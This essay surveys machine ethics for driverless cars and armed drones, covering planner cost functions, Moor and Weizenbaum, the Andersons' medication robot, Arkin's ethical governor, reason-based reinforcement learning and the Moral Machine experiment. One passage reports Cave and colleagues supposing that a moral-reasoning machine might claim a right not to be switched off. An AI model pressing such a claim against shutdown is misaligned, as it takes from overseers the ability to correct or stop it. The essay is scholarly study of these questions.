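# Whether Machines Should Make Moral Decisions in Place of People, from Driverless Cars to Drones

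## What it means for a machine to replace a human judgement

Machine ethics is the study and construction of machines whose behaviour follows moral standards. It has become a practical subject because two kinds of machine can now make decisions about injury and death that people used to make. An automated driving system is hardware and software that does all the driving while it is switched on. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Both involve delegation, which means letting a machine make a decision, within set limits, that a person would otherwise make. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about whether machine learning should supply the ethical reasoning in such decisions, and about which decisions people should keep.

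Most of the decisions are undramatic. Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road as another car approaches in the opposite lane. Staying behind the cyclist delays the passenger and may tempt an impatient driver further back into a more dangerous manoeuvre. If the car passes close to the bicycle, the cyclist bears most of the danger. If it swings wide, it shifts some of that danger to its own passenger and the people in the oncoming car, because the two cars could collide head-on. The gap it leaves affects the risk distribution, which is how likely each of these people is to be harmed and how badly. A human driver settles this in a second or two, usually without noticing the choice, whereas the people who build a driving system settle it months earlier, on purpose or by default.

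### How a driving system chooses its path

In the older and more transparent design, a driverless car works in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect signals. Perception software turns these into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed, a label such as "cyclist" and a degree of confidence in that label. Prediction software then assigns probabilities to what each object may do over the next few seconds, such as whether the cyclist will ride straight on or swerve around a pothole. A planner generates many candidate paths, rejects those that break a hard constraint such as staying on the road, and gives each of the rest a penalty score. The path with the lowest score goes to the software that steers and brakes, and the cycle repeats several times a second.

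A simplified cost function looks like this:

cost(path) = Σᵢ wᵢ · pᵢ(path) · sᵢ(path) + a · delay(path) + b · discomfort(path)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the path injures person i, sᵢ is how bad the injury would be, and wᵢ is the weight that the designers give to harm to that person. The constants a and b set how much lost time and hard braking count. Equal weights treat the cyclist, the passenger and the oncoming driver alike, while a higher weight on the passenger shifts risk from the passenger to the cyclist. Many planners replace the separate terms for each person with a stand-in, such as a penalty that grows as the car gets closer to any object. The stand-in still sets a trade-off between these people, even if nobody has ever written it down.

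An end-to-end learned system replaces most of the stages with one neural network, or with several that engineers train together. It takes in sensor data and outputs a path. Engineers train the network on a large record of human driving, adjusting it until its output resembles what the drivers did, and they may train it further in simulation with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions. No line of code specifies how much room the car will leave beside a bicycle. The network learned this from the recorded drivers, including those who passed too close, and developers must run the system through many such encounters to measure it. Some designs add a hand-written safety check to a learned planner, which restores part of the transparency.

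Values enter either design at several points. The training data reflects the habits of the people who produced it, and if few wheelchair users appear in it, the software may recognise them less reliably and so expose them to more danger. The cost function, or the reward in training, determines how much safety, speed and comfort count against one another. The threshold for detecting a pedestrian also involves a trade-off, because a car that brakes on slight evidence will often brake for nothing and risk a collision from behind, while one that waits for near certainty will sometimes brake too late. Values also enter through the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers designed and tested the system. A company that excludes narrow country lanes avoids the cyclist problem there, but also withholds the service from the people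 who live on them.

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, gave an early argument in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that computers can make decisions themselves rather than only carry out their designers' decisions. He distinguished a narrow sense of deciding, which is arriving at a course of action, from a broad sense, which includes investigating and evaluating the options. A coin toss can produce a decision only in the narrow sense. Arthur Samuel's checkers program made decisions in the broad sense, because it looked several moves ahead, scored the resulting positions and adjusted its scoring through play, until it beat a champion. Moor did not think deciding required consciousness, since people make complex driving decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

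He also distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide. Many people may be able to make a president's decisions, but an election gives only one of them the power to do so. People can give a computer that power too, and he wrote that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control." Using the computer does not mean that they are making its decisions themselves.

### What people hand over, and how much

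The least contentious task to delegate to a machine is following a fixed rule, such as stopping at a red light, keeping under the speed limit, or leaving at least the legal minimum distance when passing a bicycle. Legislators have already made the judgement, so the machine only has to measure and comply. It may measure badly, but checking whether it complied doesn't require a theory of ethics.

Applying a broad standard to a case is harder. Drivers may overtake only when it is safe, and the law of war forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians in relation to the expected military advantage. Neither "safe" nor "excessive" has a numerical threshold, and two conscientious people can look at the same facts and disagree.

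Deciding what matters goes further still, because it raises questions that no amount of information about the road can answer. Examples are how much added danger to a cyclist is justified by saving a passenger a minute, and whether a car may protect its passenger ahead of a stranger. An engineer can move from one kind of decision to another without noticing. If she turns "pass safely" into a minimum clearance, she has applied a standard. If she chooses that clearance by weighing it against delay, she has also decided what matters, even though the machine then appears to be following a fixed rule.

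The evidence needed to show that a machine makes good decisions depends on how clear the standards for those decisions are. Moor distinguished decisions under clear standards, where every result counts as correct or incorrect, from decisions under fuzzy ones. Someone who routinely wins bets on horses does not need to explain how. A clear standard does not imply a fixed rule for meeting it, since winning at checkers is a clear standard and Samuel had no rule that guaranteed a win. A professor's grades cannot be checked against results in this way, so a critic has to examine the reasons for them. Moor's example of a computer that could give such reasons was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. It used more than 200 rules and could explain how it had reached a recommendation, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found its therapies acceptable in 75%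 of cases. Overtaking a cyclist falls between the two kinds of decision. A collision is plainly a failure, but a pass that terrifies the cyclist and injures nobody does not appear in crash records, so those records measure only part of a driver's competence, whether the driver is a human or a machine.

Delegation also varies with how closely a person is involved in the decision. With a person in the loop, the machine proposes an action and a person must approve it. For example, software on a drone marks a vehicle as a target, but the drone does not strike until an operator approves. A person on the loop watches the machine act and can stop it. With people out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene before the effect. These labels are little guide to how much control a person has in practice. An operator with a few seconds and no independent information may approve whatever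 appears on the screen, so many writers ask for the stricter requirement of meaningful human control.

The engineering body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation for cars. At levels 0 to 2, a person drives with increasing assistance and must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the system drives within its operating limits, but a person must take over on request. At level 4, the system can also bring the car to a safe state without help, and at level 5 it can drive wherever a person could.

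In the cyclist case, a level 2 driver can still override the assistance and stay behind the cyclist. A level 4 passenger may be asleep, and the distance the car keeps from the cyclist depends on what the designers put into the system or let it learn.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

How much ethics a machine contains is separate from how much a person supervises it. Moor proposed a classification in 2006 that people still use, and restated it with examples in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007).

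An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. Moor mentioned the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need for enslaved boys to ride the animals. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like the cockpit device that warns pilots when they are near the ground. An explicit ethical agent represents moral principles or reasons and uses them to work out what to do, including when the principles conflict. Moor had to take his example from fiction, the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality (the capacity for thoughts that are about something) and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

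Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit agents, because full agency was too high a target, at least for the time being, and implicit agency was too low for machines that were becoming more autonomous. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a version for general readers, he gave the growing use of Predator drones and battlefield robots around civilians as one reason the subject could not be avoided. He answered several objections by comparison with chess, where a program makes good moves without consciousness or free will. The objection he took most seriously was that computers lacked common sense and worked poorly in open, unpredictable settings, but he thought a machine might still do well enough in a limited domain, such as deciding whom to help first after a hurricane.

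In Moor's scheme, a driving system with a hand-written cost function is an implicit agent. Its designers express concern for cyclists through the weights they choose, and the software compares totals without representing any reason why a cyclist should count. End-to-end systems are harder to classify. Moor allowed that a neural network might acquire ethical insight through training, and said that the line between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree. A network that reliably gives bicycles plenty of room may have learned something like a principle, or only a habit of steering, and we can't tell which from how it drives in ordinary traffic. Moor preferred to test a machine by asking it for justifications and judging whether they matched those of good human decision-makers. I put less weight on that test than he did, because language models can now produce a fluent justification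 for almost any choice.

### Weizenbaum against Moor

The dispute over whether to build such machines is older than the classification. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in conversation. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might get some of them right. He held that people ought not to give them such tasks, because computers would reach their answers "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Just Tech's page on *Computer Power and Human Reason* traces the argument to a distinction between deciding, a computation that someone can program, and choosing, which comes from judgement and takes in emotions and other non-mathematical factors. A lecture slide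 from the University of St Andrews, *What computers shouldn't do*, includes battlefield planning among the tasks that Weizenbaum would have withheld, and adds a second reason, that large AI programs are incomprehensible. That worry is stronger for a network trained end to end than for a program whose rules someone wrote.

Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused lack of information with lack of competence. A physician from outside a community may treat its illnesses better than anyone in it, and a computer may be very good at choosing drugs for infections even though it never has one. Moor also found the word "bases" ambiguous. It could mean the computer's internal workings or the justifications it offers, and Weizenbaum had not shown that either must always be unacceptable. A computer might conceivably back its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. Moor considered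 it an empirical question whether any computer would ever do so, and thought nobody in 1979 knew the answer.

He argued that "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone had rigorously tested the computer's competence, and he pointed to computers that already had a part in decisions about launching missiles. But he rejected three general prohibitions, which would bar computers from ever making decisions that people want to make, that people can make more competently, or that people cannot override. He challenged the third by arguing that if computers drove with far fewer deaths than people do, and the accident rate soared whenever people overrode them, there would be a persuasive moral case for removing the override.

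Moor's one prohibition was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them, because people judge everything else by them. He added that people remain responsible for asking whether a computer is competent and why it is better to use one, since nobody can sue a computer.

Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that anyone can keep to this limit, because values are intertwined with computer decision-making. The cyclist case gives her considerable support. The weights in a cost function are priorities among values. People choose them in a hand-written planner, but a learned system may end up with a trade-off that no one chose or has even seen. Moor's defenders could answer that people still set the training goal and can reject the result, but that answer works only if those people measure the trade-off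 and are prepared to change it.

Moor seems right on the narrower point that Weizenbaum did not prove enough to justify "always and necessarily." But a good record would not have satisfied Weizenbaum, who objected even though he allowed that some of the computer's decisions might be correct. Moor treated the choice of decision-maker as a means to human ends, to be judged by its consequences. He later accepted that a person may reasonably want to choose her own dinner even if a robot would choose competently. That concession covers decisions about one's own life, so it leaves open whether a cyclist, who has no say in who drives the car behind her, has any claim to a human driver if the machine is safer.

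Five positions on delegation recur in the later debate. Some researchers want machines to reason from moral principles, so that a machine could work out what it ought to do and give its reasons. Others would train machines on people's judgements about particular cases, since people can often recognise the right answer without being able to state the rule behind it. A third group wants people to settle the trade-offs publicly and in advance, leaving the machine to apply them. Defenders of human control hold that a person must be able to direct what the machine does and answer for it, even when the machine performs well. A fifth group would forbid delegating some decisions altogether, above all the decision to kill.

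## Building machines that reason from moral principles

The case for explicit ethical agents begins with machines that already act where they can hurt people. Driverless trains were coming into service on the Paris and Copenhagen metros when Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) asked in *Why Machine Ethics?* how an out-of-control train should steer if five workers stood on one track and a child on the other. Trains at the time could not represent the difference. Colin Allen, a philosopher, added a smaller example. When he was almost 2,000 miles from home on a drive, a credit card company's computer flagged his petrol purchase as suspicious and blocked his card. A human agent removed the block after hearing his explanation. It would be much more serious if a medical system refused someone a life-saving operation in the same way. Allen and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, later wrote a book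 on the subject, *Moral Machines*.

Designers cannot rely on listing every dangerous situation in advance. Allen and colleagues pointed out that hundreds of engineers in different companies contribute to one machine, and perhaps none of them fully understands how the finished product will respond to new inputs. They concluded that the machine itself must be able to assess whether its options are ethically acceptable. They left open whether it could ever be conscious or free, and asked only that it act as if it were a moral agent. They accepted that if research showed clear limits to such machines, people should rely on them less and intervene more.

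Another argument for explicit principles is that they let a machine explain its decisions. In *Machine Ethics* (2007), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argued that a machine lacks something essential if it gives correct answers but has no principle to cite for them. They compared this to Kant's distinction between acting from duty and merely acting in accordance with it. In practice, people can read, dispute and correct a written principle. It also gives more assurance than a language model's fluent justification, because the same rule both selects the action and explains it.

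### The Andersons' medication robot

The Andersons built their systems on prima facie duties, an idea from the philosopher W. D. Ross. A prima facie duty binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. People should keep promises, for example, but may break a trivial one to prevent serious harm. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty takes priority, and the Andersons set out to learn one from cases.

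One project started with a dilemma from medicine. A patient refuses a recommended treatment, and a health-care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The worker has three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a score for each duty, from +2 if it fully satisfies the duty to −2 if it seriously violates it.

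The program used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It began with the hypothesis that every action is preferable to every other. The Andersons gave it four cases with the right answer marked, and the same four with the actions reversed as examples of wrong answers. It then added and tightened conditions until its rule covered all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Under the resulting rule, a health-care worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or sacrifice a great deal of good. This type of dilemma has only 18 possible cases, and the rule gave the correct answer in the 14 that the program had not seen.

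The Andersons then put the rule into a robot that reminds patients to take medication. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes the rule running on Nao, a small humanoid robot that could find a patient, bring the medicine and email an overseer, typically a physician. The overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, the greatest benefit the patient could lose, and how long each would take to occur. The robot uses these figures to calculate how the scores change over time.

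As an example with invented numbers, suppose a patient refuses a heart drug. The physician has entered a maximum harm of 2 and a maximum lost benefit of 1, both reached after eight hours, and the program rounds down to whole numbers. Each cell lists the scores for harm, good and autonomy, in that order.

| Hours since refusal | Notify the physician | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
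| 0 | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, +1 | 0, 0, −2 |
| 4 | +1, 0, −1 | −1, 0, +1 | +2, 0, −2 |
| 8 | +2, +1, −1 | −2, −1, +1 | +4, +2, −2 |

On this scale, the rule has the robot notify the physician if the difference on harm is at least 1 or the difference on good is at least 3. At first only autonomy is at stake, so the robot accepts the refusal. After four hours, accepting it would allow some harm, so the robot sends the email. If the drug were a vitamin that had the same small benefit but was harmless to miss, the differences would never go beyond 0, +2 and −2, and the robot would not notify the physician.

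Unlike the rule that the program learned earlier for health-care workers, the rule in *Robot Be Good* has no condition about whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous. The article assumes an adult, competent patient. Under the earlier rule, a well-informed refusal by such a patient stands even if harm follows, whereas under the later one the robot reports it. Many doctors would regard that as a serious change. Anyone can find it by comparing two sentences, but a similar change between two versions of a neural network would be much harder to find.

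There is little evidence for the method itself. Someone could have written the answers to 18 cases in a table without machine learning. The Andersons also drew those answers from one book's discussion of similar cases and assumed that ethicists agreed on them. And much of the moral judgement goes into the scores, since somebody has to decide that a missed dose counts as −1 rather than −2.

A general rule becomes more useful as the number of possibilities grows. A later version of the Andersons' robot chose among six actions, including charging its battery and talking to a patient, based on seven duties. If each duty is scored at five levels, a single action can have 78,125 different profiles, far too many for anyone to judge one by one. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) reported a simulated robot and a real one that worked on principles drawn from agreed cases, but both were still limited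 to eldercare.

### Arkin's ethical governor

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. He hoped such robots could behave better than soldiers. The governor is named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out, and it allows the weapon to fire only if the proposal passes every check.

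First, the governor gathers evidence about the target and its surroundings from the robot's sensors and from commanders. It then compares the proposed attack with a list of constraints written in logical form. Some are prohibitions from the laws of war, such as the ban on targeting civilians, which apply on every mission. Others come from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when and where it may fight on a particular mission. The governor vetoes an attack that violates any prohibition, and permits one only if the mission's orders also require it.

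If the attack passes, the governor searches the available weapons, aiming points and firing positions for a combination that would hit the target with the least expected harm to civilians. It blocks the attack if every option would do more harm than the target's military value justifies. In one of Arkin's simulations, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The fighters were legitimate targets, but the governor blocked the attack because of their location.

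The governor needs information on whether each person is a combatant, whether anyone is wounded or trying to surrender, which protected buildings are nearby, how many civilians a given weapon would probably reach, and how much the target matters to the mission. Better sensors might supply some of this, but surrender depends on what a person intends, and military value is a judgement that an officer has to turn into a number before the governor can compare it with the expected harm to civilians. Even a governor that applies the law correctly could treat a farmer as a combatant if the perception software labels the farmer's shovel as a rifle.

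The design's great advantage is that it can only block attacks, not propose them, so a fault in its constraints can let through an attack that the other software proposed but cannot create a new one. This works because holding fire is nearly always possible and usually harms no bystander. A car in the middle of overtaking has no similarly safe option, since braking, continuing and swerving all put somebody at risk.

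### Reasons that restrict a learned policy

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, addresses how to control a machine that has taught itself how to act, a problem the Andersons and Arkin did not have to solve. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually forms a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The obvious way to add ethics, rewarding good outcomes and penalising bad ones, makes rightness depend only on consequences and puts a rescue and a prompt delivery on the same scale.

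Dargasz kept the moral reasons separate from the rewards. Her example is a robot that must carry a package across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could knock into the river, and people already in the water, who will soon drown unless it rescues them. The reasons take a form developed by the philosopher John Horty, in which a fact supports an obligation by default:

- B (someone is on the bridge) → do not push that person off
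- D (someone is in the water) → rescue that person

A default rule holds unless something defeats it. If both facts are true and the robot cannot meet both obligations, the rule with higher priority defeats the other.

The first obligation is a prohibition, which a technique called shielding can enforce by removing forbidden actions before the robot chooses. Suppose the learned policy ranks moving forward first, waiting second and turning back third. If moving forward would knock someone into the river, the shield removes that option and the robot waits. Removing options isn't enough for a rescue, which the robot's delivery training didn't cover, so a second network trained for rescues takes over until the person is safe.

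The robot does not start with all the right reasons. It may pass a drowning person because it has no rule that treats drowning as a reason for a rescue. A "moral judge", which could be a group of the people affected by the robot, then tells the robot that it had a reason to stop, and the robot adds the rule. The judge can correct the robot's priorities in the same way.

Dargasz built a prototype and tested it in simulated bridge worlds. By her account, it learned reasons from feedback on particular cases and then acted as those reasons required. She also compared it with a popular alternative, in which a robot learns to balance separate moral and practical rewards, and considered the results promising for her approach. The results show that the parts can work together, but the judge that gave the feedback was a program that followed fixed rules. The robot recovered rules that someone had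 already written, which is far easier than learning from people who disagree or change their minds.

An example in the thesis shows how much depends on the judge. If the robot learns to put rescue above the duty not to push, it may knock one person off the bridge to save another. Dargasz calls this "arguably" sound reasoning. Many people would call it wrong, and philosophers have long argued over cases in which saving some people requires pushing someone else to his death. Because the architecture is designed to make the robot follow its reasons, the robot would follow bad reasons as reliably as good ones.

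### Do the usual reasons justify the project?

The philosophers of technology van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), then at Delft, wrote the best-known critique of this whole programme, *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They argued that none of the reasons machine ethicists had given for building such machines was good enough, and they wanted the people who build them to carry the burden of proof.

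Van Wynsberghe and Robbins began with the claim that moral machines are inevitable. Robots will certainly work in hospitals and armies, but they distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home needs good training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, passes its findings to the operator, who still makes the decision. This refutes the claim of inevitability, though the Corti example helps only where a person has time to decide, which a sleeping passenger in a driverless car does not.

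They reply to the argument from harm that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines through safety features and limits on use. Lawn mowers have guards, and people do not use chainsaws in daycare centres. If the aim is to prevent injury, they would rather speak of safe robots, because the word "moral" suggests that the machine cares about people. Their reply is persuasive for lawn mowers, whose guards protect everyone at once, but less so for the car behind the cyclist, which has to divide danger between people. Even then, the car doesn't necessarily need moral reasoning, since people could decide beforehand how it should divide the danger.

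van Wynsberghe and Robbins are at their strongest on unpredictability. Nobody can foresee the next move of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and this worries no one, because it can only play Go. If a robot is too complex to predict, its owners can restrict where it works. They also see an inconsistency in asking the public to trust machines because they reason morally, while arguing that they need moral reasoning because they are unpredictable. Arkin's governor and Dargasz's shield offer a partial answer. In both, a short list of constraints that people can read limits a larger system that they cannot predict. Trust in the list is reasonable, provided that the perception software feeds it accurate facts.

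Some machine ethicists also hope that moral robots would refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer with the example of a woman who has been drinking at home and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but the car's breathalyser stops the engine. The device applies a good rule in a case where doing so may get her killed.

Others expect machines to reason better than people, since machines are impartial and do not get tired. Judging whether they do requires a standard of moral truth, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that anyone has one. Even if machines did reason better, people who handed over their moral decisions might lose the skill of making them, and many philosophers since Aristotle have considered that skill part of a good life.

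The remaining reason is that building moral machines would teach us about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that human moral judgement depends on emotion, circumstances and evolutionary history, so a program based on ethical theory would reveal little about it. This objection misses part of the Andersons' claim, because they also hoped to improve theories of how people ought to decide. They believed that nobody had explicitly stated their program's rule about refusals before.

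The critique ends by calling for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while academics continue to study the issues.

Machine ethicists and commentators, including the Andersons, replied jointly in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). They went through the reasons in turn and found that they did not all share the same ones, but they all believed that the scientific study of moral machines is valuable. That is a fair defence of research, but it largely fails to address the proposed moratorium on sales.

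Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan made a more direct case for building such machines in 2021. According to *Artificial Moral Agents*, a review by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, they argued that moral disagreement makes the task harder but not impossible, since people also disagree about human decisions and nobody concludes that humans should stop making them. Formosa and Ryan would judge the machines by the consequences of using them. Of the ten recent papers in the review, only theirs openly advocated the technology, while two opposed it and seven took neither side. The comparison with human disagreement is a good answer to anyone who demands a universally accepted theory first. But judging by consequences doesn't avoid moral disagreement, because people still have to agree on which consequences are better.

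### What could go wrong if the machines worked

Cave and colleagues (2019) are more sympathetic in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*. They think that machines capable of moral reasoning could improve the conduct of both machines and people, and that this is a good initial reason to pursue the research. But they consider it sufficient only if researchers can manage the risks, some of which would arise even if the machines worked well.

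One risk comes from value pluralism, the view that there are several basic moral values that cannot all be reduced to one. Cave and colleagues put the issue mathematically, as whether actions have a total ordering or only a partial one. In a total ordering, one of any two actions is at least as good as the other. In a partial ordering, some pairs have no ranking, and no amount of computing will find one. A driving system's cost function ranks every pair of paths, even if some pairs have no moral ranking. A set of default rules can leave such pairs unranked, which is more accurate, but the machine still has to do something.

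People face such dilemmas too, and sometimes they have to choose. One person's choice usually affects few others, but when thousands of machines run the same software, a programmer's way of breaking a tie becomes the practice everywhere they operate. Cave and colleagues call this "value imperialism" and warn that it could happen unintentionally. This uniformity also weakens Formosa and Ryan's comparison, because human drivers who disagree about a dilemma make different choices.

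The second risk is to people's own judgement. Cave and colleagues apply the "automation paradox", which the writer Tim Harford described for labour-saving machines in general. Automation hides incompetence, erodes skills that people no longer practise, and tends to fail in the unusual cases where those skills matter most. Nurses who work beside a medication robot may never learn when to press a reluctant patient, and may then have to decide in a case the robot can't handle. At the extreme, people hand over so many and such complex decisions that they no longer know what it would mean for the machines to fail.

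Some philosophers base moral status on sophisticated mental capacities such as autonomous practical reasoning. Cave and colleagues therefore also raise the possibility that a machine built to reason morally might acquire moral claims of its own, perhaps even a claim not to be switched off. They consider it unlikely that the machines of 2019 could feel or suffer. None of the three designs above comes close to autonomous reasoning in Kant's sense, so this possibility is a reason for caution about later systems.

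They suggest that if nobody can control these risks, regulators could restrict automated moral reasoning to low-risk settings. These would probably include reminders to take a vitamin but plainly not armed drones.

### Can anyone write morality down?

All three designs need moral considerations in an explicit form, and some philosophers think that good judgement cannot be put in that form. John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that however carefully someone writes a moral code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. A car might have a rule to stay at least a metre and a half from any bicycle. The rule needs an exception for a cyclist who pulls up at the kerb and waves the car through a narrow gap, and that exception needs another for a child who is only waving to a friend. Adding exceptions never removes the need to recognise which one applies, and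 on this view moral judgement consists of that recognition.

Logicians have a partial answer to this objection. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added. Non-monotonic logic allows new information to cancel an earlier conclusion. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) recommends it because people commonly understand ethical rules as defaults that tolerate exceptions. Formal rules therefore need not be rigid, but the objection still applies to the idea that a finite list of them will be complete. A default rule allows only for exceptions that someone has supplied, or that a judge adds after a mistake. On Dargasz's bridge, the robot learns to rescue people after it has ignored someone who was drowning, a mistake that harms no one because it happens in a simulation.

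Relying on examples instead of principles also has problems. Anderson and Anderson discuss a neural network that Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, trained on cases of killing and allowing to die. It gave plausible answers to many cases it had not seen. Guarini still concluded that principles were necessary, because an agent must be able to question and revise what it first learned, and people seem to use rules when they work out why two similar cases differ. This suggests that rules are part of moral judgement, even if they are not all of it.

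The Andersons' own, more modest reply is that a machine usually works in a limited domain, where it may not need a complete theory of ethics. *Robot Be Good* maintains that in many of the settings where robots are likely to work, most ethicists would agree about what is permissible. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons believe that machines should not make autonomous decisions.

This is probably the best answer to the objection, but it is in tension with the argument that designers cannot foresee every case. In a narrower domain, designers can foresee more of the cases, so the machine has less need to reason for itself. A robot must also notice when it has left the domain, which may take the kind of judgement that its rules were meant to replace. An eldercare robot can call a nurse, and a few minutes' delay rarely matters. A car behind a cyclist has a second or two, and ethicists have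 no agreed set of cases on how much the car may endanger the cyclist to save a passenger a minute. By the Andersons' own standard, the car should not make that decision for itself.

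## Training machines on people's moral choices

Anderson and Anderson would keep machines out of decisions that ethicists disagree about. Some computer scientists and psychologists see that disagreement as a reason to consult the public instead. Philosophers have argued about the basic principles of ethics for centuries, and a driverless car imposes its decisions on everyone on the road. If no expert can supply the correct principles, a fair substitute might be to collect people's considered judgements about particular cases and train the machine to choose as they would.

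Examples of people's moral choices may capture knowledge that people cannot put into rules. Combining many people's answers may also cancel out individual mistakes. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) takes this second argument from the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and his co-authors. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) argues that even if ethicists agreed on how driverless cars should behave, their work would be useless if citizens rejected the answer and refused to use the cars.

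### The Moral Machine experiment

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere opened a website called the Moral Machine in June 2016. It showed each visitor a driverless car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two groups the car should spare. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that included a baby in a stroller, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

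Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested six contrasts twice each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. The dilemmas also varied in whether the car would have to swerve, whether it put passengers or only pedestrians at risk, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, which made nine factors in all. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories, in ten languages.

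One answer reveals little about a visitor's reasons. Someone who spares a boy crossing on green rather than an elderly man crossing on red may care about age or about the law. Because the site varied the factors at random, the researchers could separate them by calculating the average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the change in the probability that people spare a group when one attribute changes, averaged over the other attributes. For age, it is:

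AMCE = Σᵣ P(r) · [P(spared | young, r) − P(spared | old, r)]

Here r is a combination of the other attributes, and P(r) is its weight. The following table uses invented numbers, and the only other attribute is whether the dilemma included crossing signals.

| Crossing signals | Dilemmas | Younger group spared | Older group spared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 640 (80%) | 160 (20%) | 0.60 |
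| Present | 200 | 120 (60%) | 80 (40%) | 0.20 |

Weighting the two rows equally gives an AMCE of ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.40. Pooling all 1,000 answers would give 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52, because most of the dilemmas had no signals. The real site also showed dilemmas without signals more often, so Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers. They acknowledge that the mix of situations on the site does not match that on real roads, so an AMCE describes preferences within the game.

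An AMCE also hides differences between people. A value of 0.40 could mean that everyone spares the younger group 70% of the time, or that 40% of people always spare it while the rest choose at random.

The real AMCE for age was 0.49. Each age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, so this means visitors spared the younger group in about three-quarters of them. This was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and sparing more lives. Visitors also tended to favour people crossing legally, people of higher status, the fit and women. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course over swerving (AMCE 0.06). Almost 493,000 visitors gave details such as their age, sex, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any preference.

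Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their moral preferences were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some places with French influence. It had a stronger preference for sparing the young, women and the fit, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. France and Spain are in different clusters, so a car that followed local preferences might have to change its settings when it crossed the border between them.

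Some of these differences are poor guides to how a car should behave. For example, visitors from countries with greater economic inequality made a larger distinction between rich and poor characters. A car trained on their answers would reflect that inequality when deciding whom to save.

The sample was made up of people who chose to visit the site. Awad and colleagues say that it may resemble internet users interested in driverless cars, but they warn policymakers not to treat its answers as conclusive evidence of what a society prefers. They are somewhat reassured that people in countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers closer to American ones. This pattern is good evidence that visitors were not just clicking at random, but it does not show that they were representative of their countries.

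### When people can choose equal treatment

The dilemmas gave visitors no way to say that a characteristic should not count. Someone who thought a car should ignore sex still had to choose between the men and the women. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this mattered by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how engineers should program the cars. About half had to say which of two groups to save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, with 87.7% choosing to save women over men. The others could also choose to treat the two groups equally, and 97.9% did so for men and women.

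In a published reply, the Moral Machine team objected to the wording because only the options that favoured one group mentioned killing. The equal option could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral version, in which the car decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half of the questions, support for equality was at least 16 percentage points lower than with the original wording, and a small majority preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. But 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender, and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status.

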